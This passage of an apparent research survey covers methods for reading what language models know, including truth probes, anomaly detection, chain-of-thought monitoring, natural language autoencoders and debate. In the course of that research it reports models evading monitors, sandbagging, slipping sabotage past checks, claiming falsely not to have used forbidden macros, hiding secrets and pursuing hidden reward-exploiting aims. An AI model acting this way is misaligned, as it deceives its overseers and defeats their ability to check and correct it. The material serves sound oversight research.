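Models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on correct ones at judging mathematical solutions and spotting common misconceptions. Wen and colleagues doubted this result, so they deleted the correct labels from their files and ran the method again, and one of them replicated the result with separate code. They also trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet without human labels. On average, it scored about as well as one trained on Anthropic's usual human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding.

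In one test, the model had to say which of two blog posts a man had written. People are bad at this and were right only 60% of the time, while the model was right 80% of the time, whether it used its own labels or correct ones. The model could presumably have labelled the posts by what a person would guess, but the search found something much closer to the truth. This is evidence against the idea that a model's notion of truth always reduces to human opinion. But it is only one task, and human guesses about it may be too erratic to form a rule that the search would favour.

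The method can find only concepts that stand out to the model. When the researchers secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun, it did no better than chance at picking out those poems, as they had expected. The search could also label claims by popular opinion instead of truth if that made the labels just as predictable.

### Harder tests in 2026

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that earlier tests made these methods look better than they are. In those tests, truth was often the most prominent feature in the data, half of the examples were true, and every question had an answer the model could work out. The researchers built datasets without these advantages and tested CCS, several other probes and some prompting methods on versions of Llama 3.1.

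When researchers added a sentence in which a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution to each mathematics problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing the tense by less than two. On statements by politicians and other public figures, nearly every method's labels matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched factual accuracy, which was what the researchers had asked for.

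Rare events caused a different problem. The task was to pick out malicious computer commands after training on data in which 99% or 100% of the commands were safe. No method that used this data achieved an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. An owner who collects footage from his vault would have a similar imbalance, since real thefts are rare.

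When every mathematical solution in the training data was wrong, CCS did at least as well as it did on balanced data. This is hard to explain, because subtracting the averages should have removed most of the information about truth. CCS did much worse when every solution was right.

The third test mixed mathematics with political opinions, which the model ought to score as neither true nor false. Every method scored the political opinions almost as confidently as the mathematics. Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many probes, and adding labelled easy questions to unsupervised training. Both sometimes helped, but not reliably.

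They didn't test methods that fine-tune the whole model, so their results don't directly contradict the successes of 2025. Their most important warning is that these methods can fail without anyone noticing. A developer would use them where nobody knows the right answers, so a probe that tracked the wrong feature could still seem sensible.

### When does an internal state count as a belief?

A truth direction is useful only if the model represents a fact in much the same way however someone asks about it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, tested this on 16 models with 4,411 facts and mathematical problems, changing the wording, format, context and language of each question. They first corrected for changes that affect all items alike, such as the general effect of switching language. They then calculated

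stability = 1 / (1 + *d*),

where *d* is how far the activations for an item still move, divided by the typical distance between two different items of the same type. A score of 0.5 means that rewording a question moves the activations as far as switching to a different fact would. The average for factual questions ranged from 0.30 to 0.64, so large shifts were common.

Stability was related to later accuracy. When questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had answered correctly were changed, it still got 83.8% of the more stable ones right, compared with 66.3% of the less stable ones. Larger models were more accurate but not consistently more stable, and a misconception can be just as stable as a fact. Adding this measure to a classifier that predicted which answers would change raised its AUROC by only 1.2 points, so its practical value is modest so far.

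The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), propose four conditions for counting an internal state as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use, meaning that the state affects what the model does. CCS tests only for coherence, and Farquhar's proof shows that coherence is far from enough. CCS is also sensitive to prompt style, which counts against its uniformity. The probes that Mallen and colleagues trained with labels do well on accuracy. The same team found that changing activations along the difference between averages affected the model's output much more than changing them along the directions from other probes, which is some evidence that the model uses that direction.

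Even all four conditions together might not rule out a simulated character. A model that writes dialogue for Alice, a brilliant physicist, needs an accurate and coherent record of her beliefs on many subjects, and it uses this record to write her lines. For the vault, the important distinction is how the predictor uses each state. Its own view of where the diamond is should affect its forecasts of physical events, while its record of a viewer's beliefs should mainly affect its forecasts of what the viewer says.

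David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), wants to interpret AI systems in terms of their attitudes to propositions, such as believing, wanting or giving something a 30% chance. He calls the challenge of recording all the relevant attitudes over time "thought logging". A single probe does much less. It covers only the statement someone thought to test, and a response to "the diamond is gone" doesn't show whether the model believes this, is considering it or is attributing it to someone else.

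Farquhar and colleagues take the more practical view that something in models' weights makes them predict successfully, whether or not they believe anything, and that an overseer wants access to it. The overseer still has to work out which internal state is responsible.

### Flagging unusual reasons

Another option is to leave the model's knowledge untranslated. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed studying cases without tampering to find the normal reason why the forecast video shows a diamond. For each new plan, the owner tests whether that reason still explains the video and rejects the plan if it doesn't, even if nobody can say what the new reason is.

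This method doesn't require anyone to find a truth direction or understand the predictor's concepts. The explanation could be too complicated for people to read, as long as a computer can check whether it applies. But good plans can also work for new reasons. If the planner finds a clever defence unlike anything in the reference cases, the method may flag it along with the forgeries.

Mallen and colleagues tried a crude version on their quirky models. They collected probe readings from every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the readings for a new question were from the usual pattern:

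distance = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)],

where *x* is the list of new readings, *μ* is the list of averages and Σ records how much the readings vary and how they vary together. With a single reading, this is just the number of standard deviations from the average. The best detectors had an average AUROC of 0.95 for telling Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones, although the researchers had shown them no examples of Bob. It helps that the comparison used hard questions from both characters, because a detector that merely noticed difficulty would have failed.

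A 2025 follow-up, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many more internal features and scoring rules. Detectors did very well on some tasks, but the study suggests they are better suited to low-stakes uses for now. All of these detectors are a much weaker version of the original idea, because they only measure whether a model's activations look unusual and don't explain why it gives an answer.

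The Alignment Research Center has largely moved on to other problems. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent account by one of its researchers, lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the programme that is "mostly on the back burner". The researcher believes a working version would fix both deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, and reward hacking. But he can't explain how it would work, and nobody has stated this hope as a precise mathematical conjecture. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic.

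The centre now focuses on estimating a network's average behaviour from its weights, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. The account's example uses the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, each scored +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose somebody checks 1,000 of them and the scores add up to 40. Ordinary sampling would estimate the average over all the numbers as 40/1,000, or 0.04. The centre's kind of estimator starts from a general argument that the average should be about zero and treats each result as information about that number alone, so its estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004.

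One reason to want such estimators is that a model could behave well in every test and still fail badly on one rare input. The centre has an estimator that beats sampling for simple networks, on average over random settings of their weights. Trained networks are harder because training builds structure into the weights, which an estimator has to take into account. The centre hopes to record this structure as it forms during training, since it could be impossible to recover from the finished weights. According to the same account, the researchers don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to do this.

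## Can a model's internal state be translated into words?

Probes and anomaly detectors produce numbers that an overseer still has to interpret. Sentences would be easier to use. Overseers already have many, because current models usually write out a chain of thought (reasoning in ordinary language) before they answer.

### The reasoning a model writes down

Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that in 2025, researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere called a model's chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. It is valuable because a model often can't solve a long problem without writing down the steps. But a chain of thought is also an output, so training can change what a model writes without changing what it does.

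OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its model GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's monitors. OpenAI saw no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, so it thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

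These findings make a chain of thought that shows nothing wrong weaker evidence of good behaviour. They aren't evidence that Astra hides its reasoning in ordinary use, because most come from tests in which the model was told to evade, and OpenAI reports that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

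Future models might write down less of their reasoning. OpenAI's Astra reportedly uses a looped design, which runs activations through the same layers repeatedly. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until people couldn't follow the reasoning at all. Overseers would then have to translate the activations into words.

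### Training on questions with known answers

A verbalizer is a language model that describes another model's activations in words. One way to train it is with questions whose answers the researchers already know. In 2024, Pan and colleagues introduced a version of this called LatentQA. They recorded a chatbot's activations in conversations where it had been given an instruction, such as to act like a pirate. They then trained a second model to answer questions about those activations, such as what tone the chatbot was using, and took the correct answers from the instruction.

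In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers on a wider mixture of about a million examples. Some were LatentQA-style questions, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. The rest required the verbalizer to predict the words just before or after the passage that the activations came from.

To show the oracle an activation *v*, they put a placeholder in its prompt and changed the oracle's own activation *h* at that position to

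*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖,

where ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*. This adds the direction of *v* at a strength the oracle can handle, whichever layer *v* came from. The user can then ask anything about it.

The oracle's answers are often wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that it will usually give one even when it has little information. The question can also suggest an answer. If a researcher asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, the oracle can give a plausible answer using little information from the activation.

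The vault's owner would also face the problem of trusted labels again. He could train an oracle only on robberies that people understand, and its answers about those wouldn't show whether it was translating the predictor's internal state or giving the answer a person would reach from the video.

Predicting nearby words needs no human labels, so developers can generate as much of this training data as they like. But the task partly teaches how to recover the input, a skill that a human simulator also needs.

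### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid questions altogether. They judge a description by whether another model can use it to rebuild the activation. A natural language autoencoder works as follows:

- The target, the model under study, reads some text. The researchers record its activation *h* at one token.
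- The verbalizer, which starts as a copy of the target, receives *h* and writes an explanation *z* of a few short paragraphs.
- The reconstructor, made from the target's earlier layers, reads only *z* and produces its own version of the activation, *R*(*z*).

Both new models train to reduce the same loss,

loss = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²,

which adds up the squared differences between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement, earning more reward when its text leads to a smaller error.

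The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *h̄* is the average activation. Suppose that guessing *h̄* every time gives an average squared error of 0.5, and rebuilding from the text gives 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect copy would score 1.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. So the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model's internal state would contain at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Training on reconstruction then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the autoencoders they evaluated.

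The loss does not require the text to be readable or true. In early trials without the initial guesses, some runs drifted into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. The explanations stay readable because training starts from ordinary prose and penalises the verbalizer for moving too far from its initial behaviour.

The two models might still have developed a code hidden in the choice of words. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the paragraphs, reworded them or translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the useful information was in the meaning of the text rather than its exact wording.

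### Changing a rhyme

The researchers tested one explanation by editing it. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, in which a man sees a carrot and has to grab it. The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the explanation mentioned a rabbit.

They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation. The reconstructor turned the original and edited versions into activations, and the researchers subtracted one from the other to get a direction, Δ. They then added Δ to the model's real activation at the line break:

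*h* → *h* + *α*‖*h*‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖,

where *α* sets the strength of the change. With a large enough *α*, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended on "mouse" or "house", for example with "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The change worked about half the time. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

This is good evidence that the explanation was connected to the planned rhyme. But adding "mouse" to a model's activations might make it more likely to say "mouse" whatever it was planning. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, while the system's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and applied the difference to the model's activations,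 the model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit didn't add the word "odd".

The behaviour in the second experiment depended heavily on small details of the setup, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it using the public version of the model. Editing an explanation tests only the edited part. The couplet's explanation also quoted a line about a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt.

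### What auditors have found

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have used the method to look for things that models represent but don't say. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code saying it hadn't. Its written reasoning didn't mention a grader, but the method's explanations described the line as a way to mislead one.

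The method can also suggest where to look for the cause of a model's behavior. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations kept mentioning the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it. This led the researchers to suspect that somebody had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and they found such examples.

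A third case is closer to lying. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The explanations of its internal state referred to deception, but only at the point where it gave the answer. Together with another method, they suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that result. The researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. An overseer who saw only the word "deception" could easily have judged the model more harshly.

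The explanations also suggest that Claude often suspects a test without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) puts the rate at 16% in a test of destructive coding and 26% on a standard set of programming problems, compared with under 1% in real conversations. The rates changed as expected when researchers made prompts more realistic or altered the activations directly, but they don't measure how strongly the model believes it is being tested. In the blackmail scenario, the explanations showed suspicion less often than the model's own words did, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

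In a more controlled test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model with the hidden aim of exploiting quirks in its scoring system. An AI auditor had to find the aim that linked the model's odd habits. With an autoencoder but no access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without an autoencoder, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for examining activations.

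This is an improvement, but the auditor still failed in most attempts. The output of an autoencoder attached to a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the aim behind them, so an overseer who picked the wrong layer would have missed that aim. Auditors who could search the model's early training documents did well without the autoencoder, since those documents described the quirks.

### False explanations that rebuild the activation

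The explanations contain many false statements. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, in which 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about people or things in it and 24% of claims about details. The rate of false claims stayed about the same as reconstruction improved.

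Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore focus on an explanation's themes and trust a claim more if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. Recurring claims were more often true, and deleting true claims harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones. They could establish both findings only for claims about the text, which anyone can check. Relying on the same signs for claims about what the model is thinking again assumes that a rule that works on questions people can check will also work on questions they can't.

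Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstructing an activation from a text shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, not that it describes the activation correctly. A passport number, for example, identifies its owner without describing her. They compare this problem to written reasoning, where people can mistake text that accompanies a process for a report on it.

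Identifying an activation may not take much information. Slava Chalnev independently developed a similar method, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the right activation could be identified from his explanations among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Ten independent yes-or-no facts could in principle distinguish that many candidates, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, even if the rest of the explanation were wrong. Simple probes were better than his explanations at classifying the same activations.

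*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment with two autoencoders trained on Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model. One started from Claude's normal guesses, and the other started from statements that Claude had been told to make false. After training, the normal autoencoder explained 70% of the variance and the one that started from falsehoods explained 68%, although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. Training also reduced the normal autoencoder's share of plausible claims from 21% to 7.6%.

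Part of the explanation may be that even the false descriptions usually quoted the passage's last word correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the paragraph about the last word reached an FVE of 0.67. The errors may also have followed a pattern that the reconstructor learned to use.

Training removed statements that were merely irrelevant. When Claude's guesses all ended with a call to destroy Carthage, that sentence disappeared from the explanations within 100 rounds of training because it took up space without helping reconstruction. A false statement that varies with the activation does help reconstruction, so the same pressure won't remove it.

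A consistent falsehood would be serious in the vault example. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "the diamond is safe" whenever the predictor represented a theft, and "the diamond is gone" whenever it didn't. The reconstructor could learn to reverse the two without raising the loss. Rewording the explanation wouldn't expose the swap, because the reconstructor would produce the same activation from "the gem is secure". Starting from truthful prose makes such a neat reversal unlikely, but the loss wouldn't correct it if it occurred. A swap limited to thefts that people can't recognise would be harder to rule out, since Claude's guesses about those would be wrong too.

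One possible remedy is to reward accuracy directly. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final stage of training in which an AI judge rewarded verifiably true claims and penalised verifiably false ones. This made the explanations substantially more accurate about the text. When they applied the reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and hedged. The judge can grade only claims that someone can verify, so the method again needs the trusted labels that autoencoders were meant to avoid.

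### Whose knowledge does a verbalizer report?

Even a true description might not come from the target model's knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on verbalizers that predate autoencoders. For example, the target was given a text that mentioned the United States, and the verbalizer had to name the country's currency from the target's activations. The researchers then asked an ordinary copy of the model the same questions, giving it only the text.

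On Llama 3, a verbalizer trained on LatentQA data and the copy that saw only the text both averaged 64%. On Ministral, the text-only copy did better, scoring 68% to the verbalizer's 61%. Questions like these can't show that a verbalizer reveals more than an overseer could learn from the input.

Li and colleagues also trained a model to recover the input text from Llama's activations. When an ordinary Llama answered the questions from the recovered text, it again averaged 64%. A verbalizer could therefore succeed by recovering the target's input text and then answering the questions itself.

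To separate the two models' knowledge, they taught the target facts about imaginary people, such as a person's country and favourite food. The prompts then gave only a name. In one version, the facts fitted stereotypes about the names. In another, the researchers shuffled them. In the last, the foods, sports and countries were invented as well. Averaged over six kinds of fact, the results on Llama were:

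| What the target had learned | Text only | Trained verbalizer |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that fit the names | 15% | 33% |
| Shuffled facts | 1% | 4% |
| Invented foods, sports and so on | 0% | 0% |

The verbalizer did reasonably well only when it could guess from the name. When it was given activations from the target that had learned shuffled facts, its answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched those facts. Li and colleagues also did the reverse, training the verbalizer but not the target on the invented facts. A verbalizer that reported only what the target had learned would have scored zero, but this one's answers matched the invented facts on 12% to 45% of questions, depending on the kind of fact.

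This failure closely resembles the human simulator's, except that the verbalizer gives its own conclusions from the text, while the human simulator gives the conclusions a person would draw from a video. If the verbalizer is a copy of the target, the two usually know the same things, so its answers are usually right even though it isn't reporting the target's conclusions. Its answers go wrong when the target has learned something the verbalizer hasn't, which is when an overseer most needs help.

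Karvonen and colleagues give a partial reply. On their own version of the shuffled test, activation oracles got about 14% right on openly available models (compared with about 5% without training) and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. They add that the facts may be hard to find in the activations. The target models correctly answered over 80% of open questions about the imaginary people, but did little better than chance when the same questions were put in yes-or-no form. Low scores on this test might therefore reflect the target model as much as the verbalizer.

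Autoencoders avoid some of these criticisms. The verbalizer isn't given a question that could prompt it to guess, and it can't copy the whole input, because its explanations are shorter than 500 tokens and the training passages are longer. But it sometimes quotes sentences from the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model with the full text would probably do well on most of the tests they used to track the method's progress.

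The verbalizer in the audit may also have drawn on its own training instead of the activation. It started as a copy of the model with the hidden aim, so it had already been trained on the documents about scoring quirks. This hardly matters to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned. It does matter to the vault's owner, who needs to know what the predictor has inferred about tonight's robbery, because a copy that hasn't seen the robbery can't get that information from its training.

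Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. The model saw either the text or only an autoencoder's descriptions of four to eight of the model's own activations. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. This is the best reply so far to Li and colleagues, because the descriptions gave the model more than it could report from the text. However, the far more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a good enough reader could find the information there.

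The researchers also set up office tasks that Qwen couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases where Qwen made up a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of its activations still used the word "mock" or "fake" for the result. The experiment's results varied too much between training runs for the researchers to use them to compare autoencoders.

The descriptions are less useful for explaining why a model acted as it did. Bazzani and Mossing tried to determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, and using better autoencoders didn't make this more accurate. They cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several ways of reading activations, including autoencoders, were no more useful than the transcript alone for predicting whether changing a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

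### Models with planted secrets

Secrets that researchers plant in a model make for a cleaner test, because the researchers know the answer and can keep it out of the text. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of secret-keeper:

- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- One gives advice suited to a woman, or to a man, but denies knowing the user's gender.
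- One follows instructions written in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits, but won't reveal what they say.

A smaller model then tried to guess each secret. Information from the activations usually helped it, but the best methods didn't use activations. One began the secret-keeper's reply with words such as "My secret is:" and let it continue. Another had it write the user's next message, since it had learned to keep secrets only as the assistant. These methods revealed the gender and the encoded instruction more than 90% of the time. They worked less well on the secret word, which training had strongly suppressed.

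Reading the activations worked less well partly because a model can refuse to reveal a secret without representing it in its activations at that moment. The overseer has to read them while the model is using what it knows. For the vault's predictor, that would be while it forecasts the video, not while it answers a question about the diamond.

Activation oracles did better than earlier ways of reading activations. Karvonen and colleagues used them to recover the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method, and the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. Autoencoders can find secret words too. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes tests on twelve models, each hiding the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The verbalizers had trained only on the original models, before those models learned their secrets,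 but their explanations still named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions.

These results are hard to explain by copying, since the word isn't in the prompt and the verbalizer never learned which word was secret. But a model that hints at the moon may produce text about tides and night skies, and a good guesser could work out the secret word from that. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, which matters less for tests in which the model only refuses to answer.

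However, all the secrets were simple, and the researchers knew in advance what kind of secret they were looking for. The guessing model was also told either that there was a secret word or that the secret was the user's gender. The vault's owner, by contrast, doesn't know what kind of trick to ask about.

### Knowledge without a name

The tests show that verbalizers can sometimes put a familiar concept, such as "moon", "female" or "reply in Polish", into words when the model won't. They don't show what would happen if the predictor relied on a concept that no person has, as in the worst kinds of ontology mismatch.

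The closest thing to a test of this is Li and colleagues' experiment with invented foods and sports, in which the verbalizers scored zero. Karvonen and colleagues had partial success with a version that used imaginary people but real foods. The zero score is weak evidence, because the task demanded one exact made-up word. A verbalizer that wrote "some kind of spicy soup" would have failed even if that was a fair description.

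Paraphrase is generally the best hope for conveying unfamiliar concepts. People explained radio waves to one another before most of them knew what a field was, and an overseer might not need the full concept to understand that a plan interferes with the camera. The reconstruction loss gives the verbalizer some incentive to find such paraphrases, since they would help the reconstructor rebuild the activation. But it would also reward using a familiar word in a private sense, as long as the reconstructor could still rebuild the activation, and an overseer would then misunderstand a sentence that looked ordinary.

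Some information in a model's activations might be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, which means that a hidden trigger makes it misbehave. The model might be unable to state the trigger even though other methods can detect it in the activations. The paper's autoencoders also leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, and nobody knows what the remainder contains. It could be noise, but the J-space results showed that a small share of the variance can matter a great deal, so a high FVE doesn't mean that the explanation covers everything important.

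More training won't necessarily add the information missing from an explanation. Bazzani and Mossing found that explanations became less accurate about the method behind a mathematical answer and about a book's period while reconstruction was still improving. They suggest that training can replace facts useful to an auditor with facts that help more in reconstructing the activation.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) instead proposes training the target model so that its activations are easier to decode. This could keep the model closer to human concepts as it grows more capable. It might also teach the model to keep part of its activations easy to decode while doing some of its computation elsewhere, much as pressure on a chain of thought can change what a model writes. To find out, researchers would need test cases in which they knew what the model had worked out, and nobody can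 yet create these for concepts that have no human name.

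## Can overseers be given enough help to check the answers?

If people could learn what the model knows, researchers would have such test cases and could also improve training. The direct translator and the human simulator score equally well in training because the overseer is right about every training question. If somebody correctly labelled questions that an ordinary viewer of the video gets wrong, a reporter that simulated an ordinary viewer would score worse. Christiano and colleagues considered three ways to get such labels, moving on whenever they found a counterexample.

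### Asking the person who made the plan

Christiano and colleagues' simplest idea is to take labels from a person who operates the vault by hand. A reporter can get around this by simulating someone who checks for every trick a person could think of. They explain why such a reporter needn't miss tricks that the direct translator catches. Suppose the operator hacks the camera through an obscure bug. If the predictor correctly forecasts a normal-looking video, it must have detected the bug, and a reporter with similar resources can detect it too by inferring what a person might have done. If the predictor misses the bug, the direct translator has no information about it to translate, so both reporters get the question wrong.

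The two reporters start to give different answers later, when an AI uses a trick that no person could have planned. It might corrupt the camera's memory by exploiting a property of transistors that nobody understands. An operator could stumble on the same actions during training, but would be as surprised by the result as the viewers and couldn't reliably label it correctly.

### AI assistants that do science

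People could learn about the transistors if AI assistants did the research and explained it to them. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" for everything people do to improve their picture of the world, from reading books to running experiments. The assistants might also mislead people, but Christiano and colleagues set this worry aside and assume that developers can train the assistants to report their findings as honestly as they can. An operator who had learned about the transistors could use them to fool viewers, and a reporter that simulated someone with ordinary knowledge would get those cases wrong.

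The objection is that there is no particular reason science and gradient descent should need the same resources to acquire the same knowledge. Science changes people's beliefs through steps they can follow, while gradient descent is not restricted to such steps. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a more powerful version of AlphaFold, which might take far fewer resources to train than a model that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does.

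As an invented example, suppose the predictor costs $100 million to train and assistants that can explain everything it has learned cost $1 billion. The owner of a priceless diamond might pay that much, but Christiano and colleagues want a method that adds only a little to the cost. If developers spend only $10 million on assistants, people will understand only part of what the predictor has learned, and training could produce a reporter that simulates someone who knows only that part.

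The paper presents this as plausible but unproven. Someone might still show that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can, with similar resources.

### Adopting the best available world model

If gradient descent is so good at learning about the world, people could use it to choose their own beliefs. This is the idea behind imitative generalisation. A computer searches through possible changes *z* to what people believe. For each one, it estimates how well people who accepted the change would predict the videos, with AI assistants to help them. It looks for the *z* with the highest value of

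score(*z*) = log P(*z*) + sum of log P(rest of the video | start of the video, actions, *z*),

where P(*z*) is how plausible people find the change and the sum covers all the videos in the training data.

For example, people might think there is a 1% chance that repeatedly accessing one part of a computer's memory can corrupt neighbouring parts. Accepting this idea adds log 0.01, or about −4.6, to the score. But if the idea raises the probability they give to what actually happens from 50% to 90% in each of 100 videos, it also adds 100 × log(0.9/0.5), or about 59. The search would favour the idea, and an operator who accepted it could label attacks that depend on it.

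Christiano and colleagues consider this even more speculative than AI-assisted science, and they describe a counterexample that would remain even if everything else worked. The score rewards people only for predicting videos. If the ontology mismatch is bad enough, the world model that best predicts the videos might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond. People who adopted that model could predict every frame without being able to tell whether the diamond was safe.

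It would be worse if the word "diamond" stayed in use but its meaning changed without anyone noticing. If it came to mean whatever makes the camera record a certain sparkle, people would confidently label a good replica a diamond.

One hope is to limit the search to narrow subjects, such as transistors, and leave people's ideas about diamonds unchanged. This seems reasonable for a vault whose owner mainly lacks technical knowledge. Christiano and colleagues set this approach aside because they are preparing for the worst case, in which the most useful world models are broad and incomprehensible. People would then have to study the new world model and work out which parts of it correspond to diamonds. They would be looking for a direct translator again, and could still find a human simulator instead, so Christiano and colleagues turned to penalties on the reporter itself.

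### Breaking a question into parts

The main proposals for training honest assistants divide hard questions into parts that a person can judge. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into parts, giving the parts to AI assistants and combining their answers. Developers then train a new assistant to produce the combined answer directly, and the person uses that assistant to answer harder questions.

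In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person judges. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has written a large change to a program. Its opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The first model defends the function by citing the documentation of a library it uses, and the opponent replies that the company runs a different version of that library. The judge can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

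The 2018 work proved that a judge with limited computing power can settle extremely complex questions this way, but it assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limits, which a dishonest one can exploit. Suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know she is wrong. She divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Her opponent, Bob, has to point to a range that does. For 8,633 he could soon find 89 × 97, but for numbers with hundreds of digits no known method is fast enough. He has to guess a range, and when he finds no factor in it, he seems to lose the argument.

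This is called an obfuscated argument, and it turned up without anyone planning it in earlier experiments with debate. To deal with it, Brown-Cohen and colleagues change what Bob has to do:

- Alice gives her answer and splits it into subclaims.
- Bob states how likely each subclaim is to be true, and how likely they are to be true together.
- Alice says whether his estimate is too high or too low and picks a subclaim to continue with.
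- They repeat this until the subclaims are simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice earns more the further Bob's estimates are from the truth, but only if she correctly predicts the direction of his error. Suppose exactly one of her ten subclaims is false and neither of them can tell which. Bob can reject her conclusion without finding the mistake by giving each subclaim a 90% chance of being true while insisting that they aren't all true. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so he is off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same at the next level, he is off by about one percentage point.

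Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do this against any dishonest strategy without vastly more computation than Alice uses. If training finds an equilibrium, where neither side can do noticeably better by changing strategy, Alice answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly. The proof assumes that Alice can answer every subclaim correctly when she is honest, that the person is right about the simple questions at the end, and that Alice's arguments are stable.

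An argument has stability *ρ* if, whenever each subclaim has a chance of at most *ε* of changing from true to false or back,

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ *ρ* × *ε*.

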